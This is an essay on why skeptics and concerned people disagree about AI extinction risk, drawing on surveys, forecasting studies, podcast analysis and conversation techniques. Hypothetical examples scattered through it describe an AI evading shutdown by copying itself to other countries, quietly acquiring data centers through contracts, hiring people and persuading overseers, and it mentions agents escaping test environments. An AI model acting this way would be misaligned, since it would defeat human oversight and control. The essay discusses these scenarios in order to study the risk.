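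The starting point matters more than it may seem. Skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and a concerned participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival requires many things to go right. Suppose that five safeguards matter, such as good alignment research, careful companies and governments that act in time, and that each has an independent 80% chance of working. If any one of them is enough to save us, disaster requires all five to fail:

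0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

If we need all five, the chance of survival is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33%

That leaves a 67% chance of disaster. Two people could agree on the odds of every safeguard and still end up at 0.03% and 67%, because one thinks a single working safeguard is enough to prevent disaster and the other thinks they all have to work. Real safeguards are presumably a mixture of the two and don't fail independently, so neither figure is a serious estimate. But two people could easily debate the odds of each safeguard without discovering that they disagree about how the safeguards combine.

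Unlike mammoths, which didn't build the hunters who killed them, people do build AI. Another group of researchers found, in a very different place, disagreement about whether building AI gives us control over it.

### Design and emergence

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used three language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, where interviews often run for two or three hours. They had transcripts of 463 episodes, recorded between 2018 and April 2025. Two of the models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated premises the argument needed, and the third compared and merged the results.

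This produced 82 arguments about extinction, of which 26 were optimistic and 43 pessimistic. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each of those pairs, they looked for the earliest premise on which the speakers disagreed.

In 37% of the pairs, the speakers first disagreed about a claim about causes, such as whether intelligence leads to a desire for control. The first disagreement was about a forecast in 27% of pairs, a present or past fact in 19% and a definition in 17%. It was about a moral claim in only 1%, although moral claims made up 15% of the premises. Optimists and pessimists apparently want much the same things. That result needs some caution, because speakers left over 90% of their moral premises unstated and the models filled them in. If a model gives both speakers the same premise,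 such as "the destruction of humanity is bad", it is unlikely to find a disagreement about it.

Truong and colleagues sorted the disputes about causes into 12 themes and saw a tension between design and emergence in all of them.

On the design view, AI is something engineers make, like a jet engine. Engineers decide what it should do, and when it does something else, they find the fault and correct it. If it causes harm, somebody built or used it badly.

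Emergence occurs when many parts interact and the whole behaves in a way nobody planned. Drivers cause traffic jams without meaning to, and you won't find the jam by inspecting the cars. On this view AI is similar, because engineers don't write a language model's abilities line by line. They train the model on enormous amounts of text and find out afterwards what it has learned. A more capable system could then have abilities and aims that its makers never chose and can't foresee.

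LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the range among experts, have both been on the podcast. LeCun argued that AI will arrive gradually, that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe as they did jet engines, through decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy argued that training produces systems nobody fully understands, that no test can rule out hidden dangers, and that a single failure could leave no chance to recover. According to the models, the two first disagree about whether people can control advanced AI at all.

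They labeled this a dispute about facts, even though it is a textbook case of the design and emergence dispute that Truong and colleagues describe as causal. The boundaries between the categories are evidently blurry, so the percentages are best read as approximate. The 1,072 pairs also come from just 69 arguments, each counted dozens of times, and all made by people famous enough to appear on the show.

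Still, the distinction is useful, and each side has a good reply to the other. A skeptic can agree that nobody designs a neural network in detail but deny that this makes it uncontrollable. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes and still produced dogs that herd sheep without harming them. A concerned person can answer that breeders were much smarter than their dogs, had hundreds of generations to correct mistakes, and could survive a serious mistake.

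Truong and colleagues think evidence can settle some parts of this dispute, such as what effect a regulation has, but can do little to settle others, such as whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from the nature of advanced AI itself.

The podcast also offers some support for the finding about long arguments. Across all AI topics, optimistic arguments had about one premise fewer than neutral ones. On extinction, nearly half of the optimists' premises were statements of present or past fact, while pessimists relied more on causes and forecasts. The two groups of forecasters differed in roughly the same way.

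### Missing information or different judgment?

A skeptic may lack information, and would worry if they knew what concerned people know. Or they may already know it and give it less weight because of expectations like the ones above.

Field's survey is the main evidence that skeptics lack information, since people who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to know less about safety research than those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. One topic in the survey was scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

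These numbers are fairly weak evidence. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The most concerned people were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning and engineering. A skeptic could use that to argue the reverse, that people fear AI because they don't know enough about how it works.

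Field also tested this more directly in a small experiment. Each person read one short text, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. The texts were a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies; a vivid account of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance.

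If a lack of information fully explained the disagreement, the readings should have had some effect. But participants read for only five minutes, and with 87 people left by that stage, each text had only about 22 readers, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Field interprets the result as a sign of robust worldviews, which fits poorly with the claim that unfamiliarity is the main cause.

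Some of the written comments also support this. One respondent objected to a text that extrapolated a trend, saying that if trends worked like that, he would be very rich from the stock market. He had the information but didn't think it supported the writer's conclusion.

The main evidence that skeptics and concerned people differ in judgment comes from the forecasters, because 80 hours of study left the skeptics' median forecast almost unchanged. The effective altruists Trötzmüller interviewed also fit this explanation, since nearly all had spent at least ten hours on AI safety and remained doubtful. The podcast fits too, because disputes about present facts were much rarer than the number of factual premises would suggest.

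Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in who took part. Field contacted mostly ordinary machine learning researchers, many of whom didn't know the basic ideas behind AI risk. The institute's skeptics had already spent months in a tournament on existential risk and still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Anyone the arguments could easily persuade had therefore had months to change their mind before the study began. The institute also chose people whose views were far apart and left out everyone in the middle.

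Both explanations can therefore be true of different people. New information has a fair chance of persuading a skeptic who has never heard the argument, but repeating the argument is unlikely to persuade one who can already state it as well as its supporters do. To find out how many skeptics are of each kind, researchers would have to take a random sample of them, give half the full eight weeks, and compare how many in each half changed their views.

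Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that personality may play a part. Their skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and were better at answering email, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The study had only 11 people on each side and no personality tests, so this is very weak evidence.

### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the 2022 tournament's short-term predictions can now be checked. Superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, the institute's follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had radically underestimated progress. Superforecasters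 had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

This is evidence against the assumption that things change slowly, at least for predicting what AI can do. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and on the Olympiad the superforecasters, who supplied most of the skeptics for the later project, were off by twice as many years as the other group.

An AI winning a mathematics medal is weaker evidence about AI risk itself. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100, and they had said news of better abilities would not change their estimates much. They can also reply that economies and governments may keep moving at their usual pace even if AI can win such medals. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much being right about 2030 should make us trust a group's view of 2100.

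The skeptics did say that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views. AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, which is at least the kind of event they had in mind, but the METR question also requires an AI to keep copies of itself running and avoid shutdown. The question's wording is open to dispute, too. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one of the criteria was much harder than the others, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers for the largest models. A skeptic and a concerned person could disagree about whether the same incident met the criteria, much as Rosenberg and colleagues feared.

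Researchers have become more worried, judging by the doubling of their median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, though different people may have answered each time. The adversarial collaboration doesn't show whether its skeptics became more worried too. Its 0.12% forecast dates from May 2023, two years before the Olympiad result, so it may not reflect what superforecasters think today.

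## Is the real objection that AI could never be that powerful?

Many people who worry about AI suspect that most objections to AI risk rest on one unspoken belief, that AI will never be very capable. On this view, a skeptic who brings up off switches is picturing something like today's chatbots, or at most a machine no cleverer than the people watching it, and the objection holds only for machines that weak. We'll call this suspicion the weak-AI thesis. If it is right, Anna shouldn't spend the evening arguing about off switches, because the real disagreement is about how capable AI could become.

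The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) comes close to saying that the real objection is doubt that AI could ever be that powerful. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then quickly surpasses human ability. The group expects its critics' "well it can't possibly do this" calculations to become irrelevant once AI improves itself. García Martínez describes a similar problem among the UK lawmakers she briefed, under the heading "Not feeling the AGI". She quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who sympathizes with people who struggle with a clumsy customer service chatbot and think, "This is what's going to take over the world?"

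### What the objections take for granted

"Just unplug it" is the plainest case. An article from O'Reilly, a publisher of books for programmers, advises, "If you notice an AI manufacturing paper clips, pull the plug, please." (The paper clips come from a thought experiment about an AI that sets out to make them and uses up the world doing so.) This advice suits a machine that sits in one room and doesn't expect to be unplugged. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go beyond human ability, points out that AI systems could move from one computer to another, perhaps while running, and that a copy can keep the original's memory as well as its code. The supermarket's AI had copies abroad, so unplugging it in one place didn't stop it.

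A skeptic can still argue that we could switch AI off. The most advanced AI needs huge data centers, there aren't many of them, and a government could cut the power to them all. This is a better argument because it doesn't assume the AI is stupid.

"We would notice" assumes that the overseers can follow what the AI is doing. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster can see every move and still miss the trap. The supermarket's managers might read every contract their AI signs without realizing that a dozen of them together give it a data center. But checking is often much easier than doing. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still tell whether a finished one is right, and some of an AI's work may be similarly easy to check.

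"It has no hands" assumes that the AI can't get anyone to work for it. The head of a mining company gets ore dug by sending emails and paying wages, and an AI that can write emails and move money could do the same. The skeptic's best reply is that miners obey her because they know who she is and the law backs her, while an AI would have to act through someone with that standing or fake it.

So each objection has a version that assumes a weak machine and a version that doesn't, and people use the same few words for both.

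### Three meanings of "powerful"

Part of the trouble is that "powerful AI" can mean at least three things:

- Human-level ability, or AGI.
- Far superhuman ability, or superintelligence.
- Control over events: the AI can turn its ability into the results it wants, even when people resist.

Ben expects AI to be very capable but doubts that it would gain power. He sees it as something like a country's best lawyer serving a life sentence, who can out-argue anyone in the prison but still can't leave. Anna can answer that the prisoner has one body and guards who know why she is there, whereas companies deliberately give AI access to email, money and computer code because that makes it more useful. Whether or not this convinces Ben, he doesn't secretly believe that AI is weak.

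People concerned about AI sometimes define intelligence in a way that hides the gap between ability and control. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* recounts a conversation in which its writer defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Anyone who uses this definition is assuming that an intelligent AI would get its way, and still has to argue for that.

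*The Power of Intelligence* describes another assumption that people concerned about AI sometimes make without saying so, which is that a superintelligence's power would be "practically unbounded". Skeptics may also have an unstated picture in mind, such as a chatbot.

People also disagree about whether AI will go from human-level to far superhuman ability. *From AGI to ASI* considers a plateau near human level unlikely, especially for large groups of AIs working together, because they can read faster than people, remember more and share what they learn directly. It adds that diminishing returns from more computing power, or hard limits on it, may determine how far AI gets. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more doubtful. It argues that many practical tasks, such as predicting a chaotic process from noisy data, involve uncertainty that no amount of thinking removes, so a very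 capable AI may not do much better at them than human experts.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that progress can hit bottlenecks. But it sees no reason why AI should "conveniently hit a wall" close to human ability. That seems right as far as it goes. We can't infer much about where a limit is from the fact that one exists, so a skeptic who puts it near the level of the best humans needs a reason for placing it there.

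### Do skeptics really picture weak AI?

García Martínez's briefings most directly support the idea that people doubt AI risk because they doubt AI could become that powerful. The staffer who thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes added "and not even very good ones!", and she calls that view relatively common. Lawmakers who had asked a chatbot for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but she doubts that even this gave them a feeling for AGI. She often jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people more of a gut sense of what is coming than any polished pitch.

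Her account shows that many people have a low opinion of today's AI, but not that their other objections depend on that opinion. Some clearly don't. The parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop a dangerous project was making a claim about boards, which may be just as wrong if AI turns out to be weak. The defeatists who asked "how are we supposed to manage something as powerful as this?" had already accepted that AI would be powerful.

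The strongest evidence against the thesis comes from the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. The skeptics' median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, about 400 years later than the concerned group's. One participant on the skeptical side wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". These skeptics' low estimates of the chance of catastrophe therefore didn't come from a belief that computers will never think well.

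Two details weaken this evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the question about displacement was about AI with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. An AI could cause a disaster with far less power than that, so a skeptic could expect dangerous AI long before 2450. The figures are also medians from separate questions. If all 11 skeptics answered both, the medians guarantee only that at least one of them gave both a probability of 90% or more and a date of 2450 or later, though the real number is probably higher.

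The skeptics may have accepted that AI could reach human-level ability while quietly doubting that it would go far beyond it, so a narrower doubt about AI's power could still be their real objection. An AI that did better than people in most fields would still be far from surpassing them as much as people surpass mice. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the skeptics' views on when superintelligence will arrive as a question for further research.

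### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have worked out the doubt about AI's power in perhaps more detail than anyone else. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats their question of whether AI is normal as the fundamental one.

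"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and then society reorganizes around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power did little for factories for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had learned to check whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, among other things. It did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases.

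None of this requires AI to stay weak. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that could rewrite its code overnight, for instance, would still have to wait for drug trial results. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum even complains, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, that Narayanan seems to expect AI that chief executives could trust with most of their big decisions, which the poster finds hard to call normal.

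But their case does include some claims about ability. They think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, because human ability includes the tools people use, which now include AI. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, much of human control becomes less secure, because an AI could persuade the people in control.

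The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users set the pace, and the most careful ones don't matter much. Hospitals may spend years on an official sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in another survey most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictation, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. It isn't surprising that the two sides disagree about 2035, since they already disagree this much about the present.

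The stronger part of the answer is about who has to adopt AI, and the AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has few regulators to satisfy and knows how to use its own product, so AI could speed up AI research there while hospitals are still deciding whether to adopt it. The resulting superintelligence could then work on the other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The group also denies that learning to drive has to take decades. Teenagers learn in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that current AI learns inefficiently from examples.

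This answer rebuts only half of the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but it doesn't stop one very capable system inside one company from doing harm. Their most important claim for AI risk is that people can control AI without aligning it, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

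Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" to mean things like ordinary computer security, such as giving a program only the access its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person either ends up approving everything without checking or loses business to a less careful competitor. A concerned person could respond that if competition weakens human approval, it may weaken limits on access too, since an AI with more access gets more done. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that law and liability already make companies accept costly safety measures in aviation and medicine. Whether law and liability would do the same for AI is a question about institutions, and two people can disagree about it even if they agree on how intelligent the AI is.

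Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would count against their view. In a footnote to the follow-up, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly building better versions of itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, which is a step in that direction, though people can still decide what the code is for. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could easily disagree about whether an assistant is "fairly general".

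### Agreeing without feeling it

The forecasters gave their 90% in writing, and people can write down a number without picturing what it means. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, describes this from his own experience in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had taken the arguments seriously for years without believing them at a gut level. He recalls looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was really supposed to believe that all this would become computers.

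Carlsmith argues that people who expect to be more worried once they see very capable AI up close should already be more worried today. Their estimate of the risk today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so it is inconsistent for them to expect a large rise.

Ben can try this on himself. His estimate of AI risk is 0.18%, and he gives a 90% chance that people will build very capable AI. Suppose he admits that if he saw such an AI running a whole company, he would put the risk at 5%. If the risk is zero when nobody builds one, his estimate today should be:

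0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0% = 4.5%

That is 25 times the 0.18% Ben gave. The rule only covers changes of mind that he expects to be reasonable, so he can keep his figure if he thinks the sight of the machine would merely scare him. Similarly, a nervous passenger can know that turbulence will frighten her without concluding that flying is dangerous. But if Ben thinks seeing the machine would teach him something, he already knows roughly what, and he should raise his estimate now.

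Carlsmith's account makes the weak-AI thesis more plausible by showing how someone could sincerely predict very capable AI and still imagine a chatbot whenever the conversation turns to switching it off. But it also makes the thesis too hard to refute. If Ben says AI will stay weak, he confirms the thesis, and if he says AI will be strong, Anna can tell him he doesn't really feel that it will.

### Is this mind-reading?

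A skeptic can reasonably resent being told what he secretly believes. He has given an argument about off switches, and the other person has replied with a theory about his imagination. C. S. Lewis called this habit Bulverism, which means explaining how someone came to be wrong without first showing that he is. It is rude, and it lets people avoid losing an argument. Anna might be wrong about the off switch, and she won't find out if she treats every mention of it as evidence of what the skeptic secretly believes.

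The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* begins by saying that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This opening is forgivable because the writer admits to the same wish and goes on to criticize their actual claims. Skeptics also point to motives when they explain away a warning as hype or a wish for status. Either explanation could be accurate, but it wouldn't tell us whether AI is dangerous.

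People who start from different assumptions easily mistake each other's premises for blind spots. In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, one of the essay's two writers told a reader who thought his claims needed a lot of context that the difficulty is "completely symmetric", and that talk of superintelligence sounds just as convoluted to someone who thinks of AI as normal. Scott Alexander later argued on behalf of the AI Futures Project that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. The two writers felt that he had missed their point, since they count tools as part of human ability.

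### Granting the capability

Anna can find out what Ben is picturing by asking him to suppose an AI has a particular capability, then seeing whether he still objects. She might ask, "Suppose an AI could plan, write software and persuade people better than any team we could hire. Would you still expect us to be able to switch it off?"

If he says no, but insists that AI will never get that good, he has acknowledged that his objection depends on doubting AI's capability, and they can talk about that doubt instead. If he says yes and explains why, his objection doesn't depend on AI staying weak, and Anna should answer it properly.

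She should describe particular abilities and leave control out of the hypothesis. "Suppose it could do anything it wanted" would settle the dispute by assumption, and Ben would be right to refuse. Here is how some common objections come out if the AI is better than any human team at planning, programming and persuasion:

| Objection | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Just unplug it | Fails if it means one machine in one room; may survive if it means every data center that could run the AI |
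| We would notice | Fails if people have to follow the AI's plans unaided; may survive if simple checks or other AIs can catch it |
| It has no hands | Fails where money and emails can hire people; survives where the work needs robots that nobody has built |
| Nobody would design it to want that | Survives, because ability doesn't determine what an AI wants |
| The board would stop it | Survives, if the board decides before anyone builds the AI |
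| Society adopts technology slowly | Survives for the economy; weaker for an AI inside the company that made it |

Gates came close to running this test on a large scale in the interviews, by describing a very capable AI before bringing up the off switch. The researchers' most common reply, that engineers wouldn't reward an AI for resisting shutdown, passes the test. Whether their second most common reply, about oversight, passes depends on how capable the overseers are. But some of the researchers thought such an AI would never exist, and nobody checked what kind of machine they had in mind when they answered.

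The test's main weakness is that Ben can grant the capability out loud and still picture a chatbot. Anna can make the case concrete by asking what the supermarket's managers would see on their screens on the day the AI rents its first computer abroad, and what would make them suspicious. If Ben can describe how they would catch it, she has learned something about oversight.

Ben can likewise ask her whether she would still worry if AI levelled off at the ability of a competent professional. If not, her view also depends on how capable AI becomes. If she would, perhaps because a company could run a million copies of that AI at once, her case doesn't depend on superintelligence, and she can stop asking Ben to believe in it.

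## How do you find the belief beneath the objection?

Granting a capability shows Anna whether an objection depends on AI staying weak, but many objections depend on something else. After hearing about the risks, one UK parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" Describing AI's capabilities more vividly wouldn't have helped, because the parliamentarian's objection depended on a belief about how people run companies.

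García Martínez says that assumptions like this often stay unspoken until they stall the conversation. Another listener with the same faith in boards might have said only "That won't happen", and she advises against accepting that answer. She asks questions until the belief comes out, then gently challenges it, for example by asking "Do you think boards always function perfectly to prevent harm?" She says most people quickly see that the belief is unrealistic and become more receptive.

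She found the right belief, but her follow-up is a poor way to examine it. Hardly anyone thinks boards are perfect, so "no" is the only sensible answer. The parliamentarian could say no and still think a board would step in if the danger were bad enough. She would do better to ask what the board would have to know and who would tell it. She could also ask whether the parliamentarian can think of a board that gave up a very profitable product to protect people outside the company, and they might have a good example.

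### Six questions

People who teach reasoning, counsel patients or argue about religion have developed several tools for this job. Combined, they give a sequence that Anna could use with almost any skeptic:

1. What do you think the next 30 years will look like?
2. Is this what you think, and what have I left out?
3. How likely is an AI catastrophe, and why not more or less likely?
4. If I could answer that objection, would you change your mind?
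5. Suppose I'm right about this one step. What would you still doubt?
6. If you were wrong, what would you expect to see?

Anna can ask Ben what he expects the next 30 years to look like. If she opens with "Why don't you believe it?" instead, he has to defend a position he may have taken up a minute ago. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, suggests asking for predictions when asking "why?" doesn't help, because people can often describe the future they expect before they can explain why they expect it. If Ben describes a 2055 with better phones and the same jobs, he probably doubts that very capable AI will arrive by then. If he expects AI to do most of the work while people still give the orders, he doubts a later step in the argument, such as people losing control of AI. Most of Gates's researchers had never thought about a similar question, so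 Anna should expect a long pause and wait for Ben to answer.

**Restating.** Anna then puts Ben's view in her own words and corrects her version until he accepts it. Restating is a basic skill in motivational interviewing, which the psychologist William Miller developed in the early 1980s for counseling people with drinking problems. The counselor draws out the client's own reasons and repeats them back instead of arguing. The economist Bryan Caplan set a higher standard in 2011 with the ideological Turing test. You pass if you can argue for the other side so well that its supporters can't tell you from one of their own.

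Polite people say yes to "Is that right?", so Anna should also ask what she has left out. The concerned forecasters summarized the skeptics' reasons well but still left out timing.

**Confidence.** Words such as "unlikely" can hide large disagreements. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, and he discovered that they meant anything from 20% to 80%. A rough number is more informative than a word, and the reasons for the number are more informative still. Ben's reason for not saying zero shows which part of the argument he takes seriously, and his reason for not saying 5% is probably closer to his underlying belief than his first objection was.

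Street epistemology relies heavily on this kind of question. The philosopher Peter Boghossian introduced the name in a 2013 book about talking people out of religious faith. Its practitioners often approach strangers, ask how confident they are in a belief, and then ask how they arrived at that confidence, mostly without arguing for the opposite. Motivational interviewers use a similar scale, but they ask "Why not lower?" so that the client will give reasons to change, because people tend to find their own reasons more convincing than a counselor's. If Anna asks Ben only why his estimate isn't lower, she is steering him. She should also ask why it isn't higher, and answer both questions about her own 9%.

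In an Effective Altruism Forum entry, a user called Pablo explains that an objection isn't a person's "true rejection" if they would still reject the view after it was fully answered. Pablo traces the idea to a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Asking "If I could answer that, would you change your mind?" can test for this. The car dealer in the earlier example could have saved himself a search by asking, "If I found you a cheaper one, would you buy it?" He might then have heard about the drive to the man's mother.

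People can be wrong about their own reasons, though. Sabien points out that someone may see good evidence against the reason they gave and only then discover that they had others. If Ben says yes, gets a good answer and still doesn't change his mind, he isn't necessarily being evasive.

**Granting one step.** The granted-capability test uses this method for doubts about how able AI will be, but Anna can do the same with any step of the argument. Ben gave the four steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.01, 0.4 and 0.5. If Anna asks him to treat one step at a time as certain, his total changes like this:

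| Step that Ben grants | His total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18% |
| People build very capable AI | 0.2% |
| It gains power over events | 18% |
| Its goals conflict with ours | 0.45% |
| People fail to notice or stop it | 0.36% |

Only one of these makes much difference. Few people have four precise numbers in mind, but Anna doesn't need them. She can ask, "Suppose it did get hold of the money and the computers. Would you worry then?"

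Anna can ask Ben what he would expect to see if he were wrong. He might say that AI agents would earn their own money for months without anybody's permission. The best answers are events that could happen within a few years and that both of them would recognize, so it helps to write down the wording. Anna has to answer the same question, which is hard because some of the disasters she worries about would come with little warning, so a quiet year can reassure her only a little. But if she says that no number of quiet years would reassure her at all, Ben has a reason to distrust her estimate.

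### The same objection twice

The following conversation is invented. Anna is having coffee with her colleague Clara, who has just heard the argument for AI risk.

"If it misbehaves, just unplug it," says Clara.

"Suppose it had already copied itself to computers in other countries," says Anna, "so unplugging it here did nothing. Would you worry then?"

"Of course. But it couldn't get that far without someone noticing. Somebody has to pay for those computers."

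"And if nobody could follow what it was doing?"

Clara thinks about it. "Then I'd be a lot less sure."

Now suppose that Clara answers Anna's first question differently.

"No, because it wouldn't copy itself," she says. "Why would it? My phone doesn't mind when I turn it off."

"And if nobody could follow what it was doing?"

"There'd be nothing to follow. It doesn't want anything."

In the first version, Clara trusts people to notice trouble, so she and Anna could usefully talk about how well anyone can supervise an AI. In the second, she thinks a machine has no reason to resist, so an hour on supervision would be a waste of time. Before arguing for anything, Anna checks her guess by asking the same second question in both versions. When she takes away the alert humans, Clara's confidence drops in the first version but not in the second.

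### Double crux

So far Anna has mostly been examining other people, but in double crux, two people examine their disagreement together. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) publicly explained the technique, which CFAR had already been using in its workshops. Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second claim they also disagree about, such that either person would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second.

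Sabien's example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One person says yes, because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks that is wishful thinking. If each would change their mind about uniforms on learning they were wrong about this effect, they have found a double crux. They still disagree, but they agree on what would settle the question, so they can look for evidence about how uniforms affect students instead of repeating their conclusions.

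A double crux for Anna and Ben might be whether an AI that controls a company's bank account could hire people and rent computers for a year without anyone stopping it. CFAR recommends that each person look for their own cruxes before hearing the other's, define the important words, and replace general claims with specific cases.

This method works best when both people have agreed to use it. CFAR warns that if the other person is already angry, a proposal to discuss "the underlying reasons for our beliefs" sounds like a trap. Someone using the method alone should approach the conversation with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and explain their own reasoning first. Sabien adds that people can tell when someone is only pretending to act in good faith.

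A double crux may not exist. Many people hold a view for half a dozen modest reasons, and losing any one of them would barely change their estimate. CFAR mentions people who each have about eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. Cruxes may also differ from person to person, as they mostly did among the forecasters. In that case Anna and Ben can each rank their reasons by how much they would change their estimates, and discuss the biggest first. Sabien concedes in the handbook that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

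### How much is a crux worth?

Anna can work out how much a question matters to someone by asking for three numbers: how likely they think the event is, what their estimate of AI risk would be if it happened, and what it would be if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues show the size of the cruxes they found with two examples, which use illustrative numbers rather than any participant's forecasts.

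A concerned person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She names an event, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment research, that has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, a change of 18.8 points. If it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%, a change of 4.7 points. On average she will move:

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points

A skeptic starts at 1% and also names an event with a 20% chance, perhaps an AI caught seeking power in a harmful way. If it happens, he will go to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, to 0.41%:

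0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.95 points

In percentage points, the concerned person's crux is about eight times as large as the skeptic's. Relative to their starting estimates, the skeptic's crux is larger, because his average move is nearly as big as his whole estimate, and bad news would more than triple that estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues compare such questions with asking an oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as asking the oracle.

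So Anna shouldn't look for something that would bring Ben all the way to 9%. If he names an event that would triple his 0.18%, he has named a real crux, even though he would still be at only 0.54%.

The two halves of each sum are equal (3.76 and 3.76 in the concerned person's case), as Carlsmith's rule about expected changes of mind requires. So neither Ben nor Anna can say that a dangerous incident would raise their estimate while its absence would change nothing. If a bad year would raise Anna's 9%, a year when nothing goes wrong should lower it a little.

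### An open conversation or a fixed list?

Mikhail Samin, who has a lot of practice at these conversations, gives three steps for talking one-on-one in *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat from AI*: identify what the other person is missing, listen to them, and then say what would help. He assumes the person is smart but hasn't come across some fact or line of reasoning, and he keeps revising his guess about which one it is. He also advises answering the question the person asked, even if a related one seems more important.

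Samin recommends practicing with circling, a group exercise in which people sit together and say what they think is going on inside one another. He values it because it showed him how often his guesses about people were wrong. He also thinks speakers who don't understand the technology and are relying on experts should say so, and should take back anything that turns out to be even slightly inaccurate.

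The weakness of this method is that it always assumes the skeptic is missing something. That may be true of someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence, but the skeptical forecasters could already state the argument for AI risk, and with them the speaker might be the one missing something.

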